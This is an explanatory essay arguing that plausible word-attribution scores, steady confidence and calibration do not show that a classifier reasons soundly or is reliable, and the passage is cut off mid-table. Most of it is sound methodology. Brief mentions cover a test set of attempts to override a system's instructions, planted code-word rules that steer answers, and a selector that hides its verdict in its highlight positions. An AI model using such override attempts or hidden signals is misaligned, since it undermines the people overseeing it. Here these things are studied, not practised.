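# Feature attributions as evidence of model reliability: why highlighting the right words does not show sound reasoning

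## Feature attributions and the argument that they show a model is reliable

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that divides the credit for one output of a machine-learning model among the parts of the input. For a text, each word receives a score, and a high score means that the word contributed a lot to the answer. Modern models perform too many calculations for anyone to follow, so the scores serve as a short substitute for tracing them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define an attribution narrowly as a breakdown of a single prediction into contributions, whereas explanation in general also covers rules and comparisons with similar cases.

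If the highest-scoring words are the ones a knowledgeable person would have picked, and the model also seems sure of its answers, people often draw the much broader conclusion that it reasons well and that others can depend on it. This conclusion combines several separate claims, which are easier to tell apart in a concrete case.

### A triage note and its word scores

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive at an emergency department. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, assembled synthetic triage notes to audit a group of small, fast models. One note describes a 31-year-old man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech that began 40 minutes earlier. He also wears reading glasses, has seasonal allergies and came by ambulance at a relative's insistence. The droop and slurred speech point to a stroke, so he needs immediate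 care.

Delaunay gave the note to Tev1-4B, a text classifier from the company Together AI. A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Tev1-4B returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no sentences. For this note, it returned a probability of 0.987 for "immediate". Software often reports the top probability, or a number computed from it, as the model's confidence.

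A program cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, before a model processes it. A common word is usually one token, while a blood-pressure reading such as 68/40 often becomes several. Delaunay scored whole words rather than tokens because a score for half a reading would mean little to a doctor, and because different models cut the same text differently.

Methods for computing the scores fall into three main families:

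- Gradient-based methods measure how fast the output changes as the input changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, which *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses alongside SHAP, adds up these rates of change on the way from a reference input to the real one.
- Removal-based methods delete words and record what happens to the output. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time; LIME deletes many random combinations and fits a simple weighted sum to the results; SHAP also works with combinations, and gives each word a share of the output by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value.
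- Attention-based methods use the weights with which a language model mixes information from different tokens. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, treats the tokens with the highest weights as the model's reasons.

Delaunay ran all three removal-based methods on the stroke note. The version of SHAP was KernelSHAP, which estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. Each score below is the word's contribution to the probability of "immediate", and a dash means the word was not among that method's top five.

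| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| droop | 0.007 | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| slurred | – | 0.052 | 0.154 |
| sudden | – | 0.032 | 0.128 |
| speech | – | 0.031 | – |
| ambulance | – | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| emergency | – | – | 0.124 |
| insistence | 0.004 | – | – |
| glasses | 0.005 | – | – |
| minutes | 0.008 | – | – |
| arrived | 0.005 | – | – |

The leave-one-out scores are tiny because the signs of stroke overlap. When "droop" is removed, the slurred speech still indicates a stroke, so the probability barely changes. LIME and KernelSHAP assign much higher scores to the stroke words. However, KernelSHAP also ranks "ambulance" second and "emergency" fourth, although neither is a symptom.

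To judge whether scores fall in sensible places, researchers need a record of the words that people consider decisive. The usual record is a human rationale, the set of words or passages that people mark as the reason for the correct answer. A nurse marking the stroke note would presumably underline "sudden facial droop" and "slurred speech" and leave the reading glasses alone. The underlined words are then the human-salient tokens of the note. (Delaunay's triage notes had no annotators. The clinical signs planted in each note served as the marked set.)

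In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gathered seven datasets with human rationales, on material ranging from film reviews to reports of clinical trials. Where they could measure agreement between annotators, it ranged from about 0.62 to 0.85 depending on the dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also note that a rationale has to be enough to support the answer but need not include all the evidence. An unmarked word with a high attribution score may therefore be real evidence that the annotator had no need to mark.

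Comparing a model with these marks is a way to look for differences between the patterns it has learned and a human understanding of the task. Training rewards a classifier for producing the right labels, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that the patterns that achieve this need not match a human understanding.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a hospital tries the classifier on a few hundred notes. The probability of the chosen answer is nearly always high, and the top-scoring words are nearly always symptoms. Someone on the staff might reason like this:

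1. The model is consistently confident.
2. The attribution correctly reports what drove the model's output.
3. The attribution falls on human-salient tokens.
4. A model driven by those tokens uses them as a competent person would.
5. So the model reasons soundly and people can rely on it.

A model reasons soundly, in this sense, if it reaches its answer by a rule that stays correct when misleading cues change or disappear. It is reliable if it is usually right on the inputs it will receive in use, including inputs unlike its training data. Published versions of the argument tend to go straight from the overlap between attributions and human judgement to the conclusion that the model is reliable, without stating the steps in between.

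The argument goes back to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. It gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this list with their medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction.

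The LIME paper also gives an example of accuracy misleading people. A classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% right on posts held back from training. LIME showed that its answers depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier was relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what makes the answer correct.

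That case is persuasive because the highlighted words were absurd, which is a good reason to reject a model if the scores are accurate. Sensible words are a weaker reason to accept one, since a bad rule can use sensible words too. Ribeiro and colleagues nonetheless presented explanations as useful for both decisions, and later clinical papers focus mostly on the decision to accept.

Attributions also appeal because they are faster to produce than new test data. On the faster models in Delaunay's audit, a full SHAP analysis of one input took between 13 and 54 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, while collecting and labelling notes from a second hospital would take months.

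Explanation methods are now common in some parts of medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 systematic review of models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported one, most often SHAP. They are still unusual in research on kidney disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, another 2026 review, counted 16 studies out of 169 and warned that the presence of SHAP or LIME alone did not show that the explanations were meaningful or stable. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, an emergency-department study at the Mayo Clinic in Phoenix, listed among its hypotheses that SHAP would pick out "clinically intuitive features". *X-FEMR* (2026) compares simpler stand-ins for a large model of health records. It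 computes the share of tokens from the SHAP analysis that appear on a list of clinically relevant tokens, and uses this score to find the stand-in that best captures "clinically meaningful reasoning".

Each premise needs its own evidence. Steady confidence is evidence that a model is reliable only if high probabilities go with correct answers, and showing that requires counting right and wrong answers at each level of confidence. A classifier could return 0.98 for every note and be wrong on a third of them.

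An attribution's accuracy, which researchers call faithfulness, can be tested only by experimenting on the model itself. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions. To use SHAP, for instance, researchers must decide what it means for a word to be absent. Delaunay deleted the word but could have replaced it with a placeholder, and the scores depend on that choice.

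Plausibility, the overlap between the highlighted tokens and those people consider important, is the easiest claim to check. Competent people need to mark the important words, preferably before anyone has seen the model's scores, because it is easy to find a medical explanation for almost any list of medical words after seeing it. DeYoung and colleagues state explicitly that such agreement does not establish that the model relied on the marked words, so it cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

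The argument depends mostly on a claim that is rarely stated, that the model uses the words as a competent person would. A score measures the size of a word's contribution, but not the rule that connects the word to the answer. For example, a nurse would see no sign of stroke in a note that reads "no facial droop, speech normal", but a classifier with the crude rule "droop means immediate" would rush the patient to resuscitation. On the original stroke note, though, both the crude rule and the nurse's rule could give "droop" a high score. Telling the rules apart requires testing the model on altered notes, and then on notes from other places and other kinds of patient, because the conclusion that the model is reliable is about inputs that nobody has inspected yet.

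### Two clinical papers that make the inference

*A pediatric emergency prediction model using natural language process* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to predict which children would receive emergency treatment, using real notes from the records of 87,759 patients at a children's emergency department in South Korea. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who received emergency treatment above a randomly chosen child who did not, was 0.839; guessing gives 0.5. Plots also showed good agreement between predicted and observed risk. Choi and colleagues then compared the model's word scores with an emergency specialist's judgement. In the note they print, the specialist had marked "86 days old", "less than 100 days old" and "temperature of 38.2 degrees", and the model highlighted similar passages.

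Choi and colleagues discuss this agreement alongside the accuracy results and describe the model's "high reliability and precision". The accuracy results support part of that description, but they come from a single hospital. Choi and colleagues name the lack of outside data as a significant limitation that may have inflated the figures. Agreement with a specialist on notes from the same hospital does not remove that limitation.

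A study of dementia diagnosis infers reasoning from attributions more openly. In *Schema-Adaptive Tabular Representation Learning with LLMs for Generalizable Multimodal Clinical Reasoning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address the problem that medical databases record the same facts under different column names, so a model trained on one database tends to fail on the next. Their system rewrites each table entry as a short statement, such as "Gender of the subject: Female", converts the statement into numbers with a pretrained language model, and combines the results with brain scans when available. They trained it on an American dementia database with more than 200,000 visits by 44,656 people.

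Mao and colleagues ran SHAP to find out what the model had learned about Alzheimer's disease, and plotted the ten most influential features, which were table columns rather than words in a note. A history of seizures raised the predicted probability of Alzheimer's, and a history of Parkinson's disease lowered it. Medical and medication histories dominated the plot, and no feature from the brain scans made the top ten. Mao and colleagues concluded that the model's decisions come from "linguistically grounded clinical reasoning rather than superficial correlations", and that the plot showed "genuine language-based understanding" emerging.

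The plot does not justify that conclusion. Mao and colleagues report no test of whether the SHAP scores track what drives the model's output. They also report no list, made beforehand, of the predictors neurologists would expect, so "clinically coherent" is their own interpretation of the result. Even if that interpretation is right, a model can use clinically sensible variables and still rely on a mere correlation. For example, a model that had only learned that people with recorded Parkinson's disease seldom have an Alzheimer's label in this database could produce the same downward effect. The missing scan features are no better as evidence of clinical reasoning, because only 308 of the 44,656 people (under 1%) had scans, which gave the model little opportunity to learn from them.

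The paper has stronger evidence than the plot. Averaged over 13 diagnostic labels, the model scored an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.680 for a panel of 12 board-certified neurologists who assessed 100 cases, and 0.868 for TabPFN, a leading model for tabular data. Mao and colleagues also applied their model, with no further training, to a second dementia database that has different columns. It averaged 0.727 there, while a version with random numbers in place of the language model's output scored 0.513, about the level of guessing. After further training on just 300 records from the second database, the model reached 0.936, compared with 0.721 for a model trained from scratch on the same number of records.

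These transfer results are evidence about reliability because they show how the model performs on data unlike its training data. They are also good evidence that the language model helps to match columns that mean the same thing. They don't settle the claim about superficial correlations, since a correlation present in both databases would also transfer. The drop from 0.904 to 0.727 is large enough to matter to any clinic considering using the model on its own unmodified records. Mao and colleagues add that performance may fall further where column names are cryptic, such as "Var1", a weakness that a plot of Alzheimer's predictors would not show.

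## Plausible, faithful, reliable and sound: four separate properties

Mao and colleagues make claims about how their model reasons and how well it works elsewhere. These claims concern different properties, though people often call a model "trustworthy" based on either. Plausibility and faithfulness are properties of an explanation, reliability is a property of a model, and soundness is a property of the rule the model has learned.

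### What each property compares

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. It depends on the audience, so the same highlighted words may satisfy a nurse and puzzle a neurologist. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate explanations or by computing how much the explanations overlap with a human rationale. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

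Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. It depends only on how well the explanation matches the model, so neither people's opinions nor the correct answer should affect it. If the model made a decision for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will show that reason.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness and warned that many researchers were confusing the two. They imagined a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and relies on a convincing explanation whose reasons played no part in that prediction. They argued that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also treated faithfulness as a matter of degree, since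 any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the computation. Researchers usually estimate faithfulness by removing words and measuring the effect on the output, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating it as an open problem.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time over "an appropriate range of cases". He means a tendency to be right, which a good past record suggests but does not guarantee. The range matters because an algorithm may be reliable only in one place. Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, although critics thought IBM exaggerated that success. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors'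 best diagnoses.

Soundness depends on how well the model's rule fits the task. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact definition of part of this idea, called counterfactual invariance. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, such as whether a stroke patient wears reading glasses. Let X(z) be the note the nurse would have written if Z had the value z and everything else were the same. A model f is invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′, which here means that its answer is the same whether or not the patient wears glasses.

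A sound rule must also give a different answer when a change to the note makes a different answer correct, as when "facial droop" becomes "no facial droop". Invariance alone is not enough, because a classifier that returned "immediate" for every note would pass any invariance test.

Veitch and colleagues leave the decision about what belongs in Z to whoever is analysing the application. The right choice is not always obvious. For example, ambulances tend to bring sicker patients, so a hospital could reasonably argue either way about whether a triage model should use the word "ambulance".

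Good test results do not settle whether a rule is sound, as a small experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* shows. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned positions instead of shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, because the moons were smaller. Tests on similar pictures could not have distinguished between rules based on shape, position and pixel count.

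Soundness helps with reliability under some conditions. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for certain causal structures, the invariant model that does best on the training data is also the best invariant model on new data where only the misleading association has changed. They assume that the causal relationships and the overall frequency of each answer stay the same. They do not prove that this model will be accurate enough to use.

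### Constructed cases in which the properties come apart

Suppose a triage classifier was trained on notes from a hospital where nearly every patient who came by ambulance needed immediate care. It returns "immediate" whenever a note contains "ambulance". An attribution that gives the whole score to that word faithfully explains the output, even though the classifier is relying on a shortcut.

Another classifier returns "immediate" if the patient has any sign of stroke. This rule is sound, at least for strokes. When a note reports both facial droop and slurred speech, leave-one-out gives each sign a score of zero, because removing one still leaves the other and the output doesn't change. If the hospital presents those zeros as a list of what the model ignored, it gives an unfaithful explanation of a sound model.

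Suppose the registration desk adds the code "R1" to the note of every patient who goes straight to the resuscitation room. A classifier that looks only for "R1" will be right nearly every time. The hospital pairs it with a separate program that imitates how nurses underline notes. Staff see correct answers with the symptoms highlighted, but the classifier ignores the symptoms.

The table adds the crude rule "droop means immediate", which fails on notes that say there is no droop.

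| What triggers "immediate" | Explanation shown | Plausible | Faithful | Reliable | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "ambulance" | Whole score on "ambulance" | No | Yes | Only where ambulances bring urgent cases | No |
| Any sign of stroke | Zero for each sign | No | No | Yes, for strokes | Yes |
| The code "R1" | Symptoms highlighted | Yes | No | Yes, while the desk keeps its habit | No |
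| The word "droop" | Whole score on "droop" | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The "droop" classifier is the most awkward case for the argument from attributions to soundness, because its explanation is both plausible and faithful.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. They would benefit only because plausible highlights happened to accompany correct answers. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* proves a related result about people who accept or reject a model's answers according to how plausible the explanations are. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, the person and the model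 together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

### Reading more into a highlight than it reports

Checking whether an attribution is faithful requires a definition of what its scores mean. On the stroke note, "droop" scored 0.007 with leave-one-out and 0.105 with KernelSHAP. If a score means the drop in probability when only that word is removed, 0.007 is correct and 0.105 is far too high. But 0.007 is far too low if a score means the word's share of the combined effect of overlapping signs.

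Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement between tests of faithfulness arises because the tests are based on different meanings of highlighting. Highlighting a set of words might mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce it by themselves. Tests based on different meanings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the explanation should determine which meaning applies. American lenders, for example, must give the principal reasons when they refuse someone credit, partly so that the applicant can correct errors or improve a later application.

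In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people supply their own story about why the model chose the highlighted words. Their examples come from two-part systems, in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor gives the answer after seeing only those words. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor saw nothing else.

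Jacovi and Goldberg invent a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In their example, "Iran" often occurs in negative reviews in the training data, and the selector has learned to choose words people would mark. The selector detects "Iran", infers a negative verdict, and passes on "disappointed" because that word will lead the predictor to the same verdict. The highlight correctly shows the predictor's input. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer, but a reader would naturally conclude that the system misjudged "disappointed".

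The selector can also encode its own classification of the text in the pattern of the highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a system's answers from the positions of the highlighted words alone. For one system that judged film reviews as positive or negative, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information that no reader would think to look for, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

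*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) suggests why people so readily infer a model's reasoning from its highlights. It proposes that people interpret a heat map over an image by comparing it with the one they would have drawn to justify the same answer. A nurse who sees a triage model highlight the same words they underlined may therefore assume that it followed the same reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg think more plausible highlights would not solve this problem, because the reader needs to understand the decision, not be persuaded by it. They propose making the prediction from the full text first, then choosing words that produce the same answer by themselves. Such a highlight supports only the claim that these words are enough for this model to give this answer, not that the model used nothing else.

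### Why perfect scores on both counts would leave a gap

Even once "faithful" is defined, a faithful attribution describes only the model. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) discuss scientists who train a model on a phenomenon, explain the model, and take the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. They ask what would follow if the model were perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful.

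Oh and Jin describe a chain, f ← h* ← g*, in which the model h* approximates the phenomenon f and the explanation g* approximates the model. Scientists check reliability by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the causes and mechanisms that produce the outcomes. Oh and Jin conclude that no combination of the two results can establish that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

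One of their three supporting cases is a real study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the symbols that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were predictive because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps were faithful throughout, but they displayed reliance on a marker in the same way as reliance on cloudy lung tissue, so readers needed knowledge of radiology to tell which was medically relevant.

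Testing at new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but Oh and Jin argue that some shortcuts would go undetected however many hospitals researchers tested. Suppose that the way staff position a patient for the X-ray matches the diagnosis in every testable population. A model that relies on positioning and one that relies on signs of disease will then give identical answers on all the available data, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but by assumption ordinary data contain no such patient. Researchers must therefore create the case, by editing an image or by finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both methods require prior knowledge about the disease or hospital practice.

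In Oh and Jin's remaining case, which involves no shortcut, two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one has an internal structure like the phenomenon's. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who has the model with the similar structure will form a true belief about the mechanism, while one who has the other model will form a false belief on equally good evidence. Oh and Jin conclude that the true belief is a matter of luck.

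Oh and Jin's pair of models also contradicts an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They reported this assumption without defending it.

Oh and Jin accept that if engineers built the right causal structure into the model from the start, a faithful explanation would describe the phenomenon too. But they point out that the engineers would have supplied that knowledge themselves, so reliability and faithfulness would not have revealed it.

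Their conclusion is about mechanisms, but soundness does not require a particular mechanism. A triage model would count as sound if it gave the right answer for every possible note, including notes that researchers had altered, even if it worked nothing like a human body or a nurse's brain. The positioning case therefore matters most for the hospital's argument, because it shows that a model can pass every available test of accuracy, have a faithful explanation, and still follow an unsound rule.

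### When reliability is enough

Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if they can't see how it works. Many people trust microscopes for similar reasons. Experts built and calibrated them using known optics, and a scientific community has checked what they show.

Oh and Jin agree with the reliabilist about prediction. If a hospital only wants to know whether to act on the answer "immediate", and the classifier has proved accurate on the kinds of patient it will see, the staff have good reason to act on the answer and don't need the attributions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making (2025)* points out an uncomfortable consequence of this view, that a doctor who disagrees with a more reliable system ought to defer to it, but concludes that reliabilism is not currently enough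 to settle such disagreements.

On the reliabilist view, we are justified in believing a classifier only where it is reliable. The "R1" classifier deserves belief while the registration desk keeps its habit, but its past accuracy doesn't show how it will behave when the desk changes its software. Predicting that requires knowing the classifier's rule.

Durán does not treat accuracy on a test set as sufficient either. He discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people by their faces. Its AUROC was 0.954, but Durán denies that this justifies believing anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network had no information about. He compares the network with Ptolemy's astronomy, which made accurate predictions from a mistaken account of how the planets move. Durán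 bases an algorithm's reliability on several sources, including technical validation, expert knowledge of the subject and open scientific debate.

### When a plausible attribution counts as evidence

Plausibility could still be a clue to soundness if sound models produced plausible attributions more often than shortcut models did. According to the law of likelihood, an observation supports one hypothesis over a rival if it is more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*). The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support, so neither probability is enough on its own.

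Plausible attributions can be weak evidence that a classifier is sound. Nobody has measured the relevant rates, but suppose that half of all triage classifiers are sound and half rely on shortcuts, and that plausible attributions appear in 90% of the sound ones and 70% of the shortcut ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Among 200 classifiers, 90 sound ones and 70 shortcut ones would have plausible attributions, so seeing plausible attributions raises the probability that a classifier is sound from 0.50 to 90/160, or about 0.56.

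The result depends as much on the 70% figure as on the 90%. If only 10% of shortcut models had plausible attributions, the same observation would raise the probability of soundness to 0.90, and if 90% of them did, the probability would remain at 0.50. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets a related requirement, that any check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

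Implausible attributions are more informative in this example. They appear in 10 of the 100 sound classifiers and 30 of the 100 shortcut classifiers, so seeing one lowers the probability of soundness from 0.50 to 0.25. The absurd words in the LIME paper's religion example were this stronger kind of evidence.

Not all statisticians would accept the calculation. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the law of likelihood. Likelihoodists accept the law but apply it only where each hypothesis gives the observation an exact probability. The hypothesis "this model uses a shortcut" does not give one, because there are many possible shortcuts. The example still shows that the hospital would have to estimate how often shortcut models highlight sensible words.

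Looking at more notes may not help much, because notes that go through the same classifier are not independent tests of its rule. A classifier with the rule "droop means immediate" will highlight "droop" in every note where that word decides the answer, and a nurse may approve every time. If ten notes were independent tests with the same ratio, ten plausible attributions would raise the probability of soundness to about 0.93. If instead each classifier's attributions are either always plausible or never plausible, the probability is still about 0.56 after several hundred notes.

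## What consistent confidence does and does not show

The hospital's argument began with the observation that its classifier is consistently confident. "Consistent" can mean at least three things here. A model may return the same answer every time it runs on the same note. It may keep its answer after a small change of wording, such as "speech is slurred" for "slurred speech". Or it may give its chosen answer a high probability on nearly every note.

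A model that applies a wrong rule every time can be consistent in all three ways. Given a note that reads "no facial droop", the "droop means immediate" classifier makes the same mistake on every run. Rewording the rest of the note makes no difference, because "droop" is still there. If nearly all the training notes containing "droop" described emergencies, the probability it assigns to "immediate" will also be close to 1. Consistency suggests that the model follows some fixed rule, but sound and unsound rules both produce it.

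### Stable answers that are wrong

The classifiers in Delaunay's audit make no random choices, so repeating a request returned exactly the same numbers, and this consistency is not evidence of reliability. Language models that write text usually pick each word partly at random, so agreement between their runs is more informative, but they can still repeat their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested how well models that accept images can follow a path and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Such matches would rarely happen by chance because there are so many possible sequences.

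In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) separated repeatability from sensitivity to wording. She gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity and asked them to select genes by stated criteria. A standard statistical program supplied the reference answers. In one task, the models chose the top 20 from a group of borderline genes, and each model returned the same list on all ten of its runs. Riasat scored each list by dividing the number of genes it shared with the reference list by the number that appeared on either list. Gemini scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 0.14 and Claude 0.

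Riasat also asked for the top 20 genes using two slightly different prompts. Gemini's two lists had an overlap of only 0.08, while Claude's were identical. Claude, the model least affected by wording, had found none of the reference genes. Some change between the lists may have been reasonable, because one prompt put more weight on statistical significance and the other on effect size. The study also used only one table of data.

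### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match its actual accuracy, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the model's confidence.

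A test set is too small to check every value of p separately. Researchers instead group the answers into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Here |B| is the number of answers in bin B and n is the total number. Suppose a triage model classifies 100 notes, and its answers fall into two bins:

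| Confidence bin | Notes | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The model is overconfident in the top bin and underconfident in the other, and the two errors cancel in the overall averages. Its average confidence over all 100 notes is 0.83, and it got 83 right, so comparing only the overall averages would have shown no error.

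A low ECE does not make a model useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always returning the overall frequency of each answer. If 60% of a hospital's patients are non-urgent, a program that returns "non-urgent, 0.60" for every note has an ECE of zero and is perfectly consistent, but it labels every stroke patient non-urgent.

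Similarly, a classifier that always returns a confidence of 0.98 is calibrated if it is right on 98% of notes, but its confidence doesn't help staff find the 2% it gets wrong.

### Why calibration may not carry over to new data

Calibration depends on the population of inputs as well as on the model. Suppose that at one hospital, 95 of every 100 patients who arrive by ambulance need immediate care. A classifier that returns "immediate, 0.95" whenever a note contains "ambulance" is calibrated on those notes. At a second hospital, ambulances also bring patients for routine transfers, and only 60 of every 100 ambulance patients need immediate care. The classifier still returns 0.95 because the notes still contain "ambulance", so its confidence is 35 percentage points too high.

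Correcting a model's probabilities in advance does not guarantee that they will stay accurate when the inputs change. Guo and colleagues found that a simple correction called temperature scaling often worked well. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose that number using examples with known answers, and the method assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution as those examples.

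Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption fails. They distorted the images given to a set of classifiers in 16 ways, each at five intensities. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low for mild distortion but rose significantly as the distortion increased. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better under heavy distortion. In another experiment, they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of a completely different kind. Most methods still gave high-confidence answers, although no available answer could be right.

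### What the confidence number contained in Delaunay's audit

Delaunay's audit, published in November 2026, covers seven openly available models from three architecture families. They have between 0.42 billion and 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Like Tev1-4B, the model that classified the stroke note, all seven return probabilities instead of text. Delaunay compared them with two general-purpose language models, Gemma4-8B and Qwen3.5-4B, the second of which shares its underlying network with Tev1-4B.

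He used five test sets of 300 items each:

- e-SNLI, pairs of sentences for which the model must judge how the meaning of one relates to that of the other
- HANS, sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts based on grammar
- synthetic triage notes
- Tensor Trust, a mixture of harmless queries and attempts to override a system's instructions
- routine medical notes paired with planted rules, which make the answer depend on a code word

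The models ran on a program called Ollama, which returned a "confidence" value alongside the probabilities. Its documentation describes this value loosely as showing how concentrated the probabilities are. Delaunay worked out that Ollama computes it from the probabilities alone, and that the formula had changed between two releases. For K possible answers with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the formulas are:

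- version 0.40.13: confidence = 1 − H(p) / ln K, where H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ
- version 0.40.16: confidence = (max p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

H(p) is the entropy, which is greatest when all the answers are equally probable. Both formulas give 1 when one answer has all the probability and 0 when the answers are tied.

For the probabilities (0.896, 0.061, 0.043), the older formula gives 0.632 and the newer one gives 0.844. A hospital that updated its software would have seen the reported confidence rise by 21 points with no change in the model or the note. Neither number is the probability that the answer is correct. For a given number of answers, the newer one is a fixed rescaling of the top probability, so it ranks predictions in the same order as the top probability does and adds no information.

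The confidence value can also mislead when a developer merges answers. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.40 and two other answers 0.30 each, and the developer merges those two into "non-entailment". The merged answer wins with a probability of 0.60, but the confidence value is still 0.10 because Ollama computed it before the merge, from the original top probability of 0.40. On HANS, where Delaunay merged answers this way, the confidence value separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the merged probability did for all seven models.

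### HANS, a test of grammatical shortcuts

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), the paper that introduced HANS, the authors describe three crude rules that often give the right answer to such questions:

| Crude rule: answer "entailment" if… | First sentence | Second sentence, wrongly accepted |
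|---|---|---|
| all the words of the second sentence appear in the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
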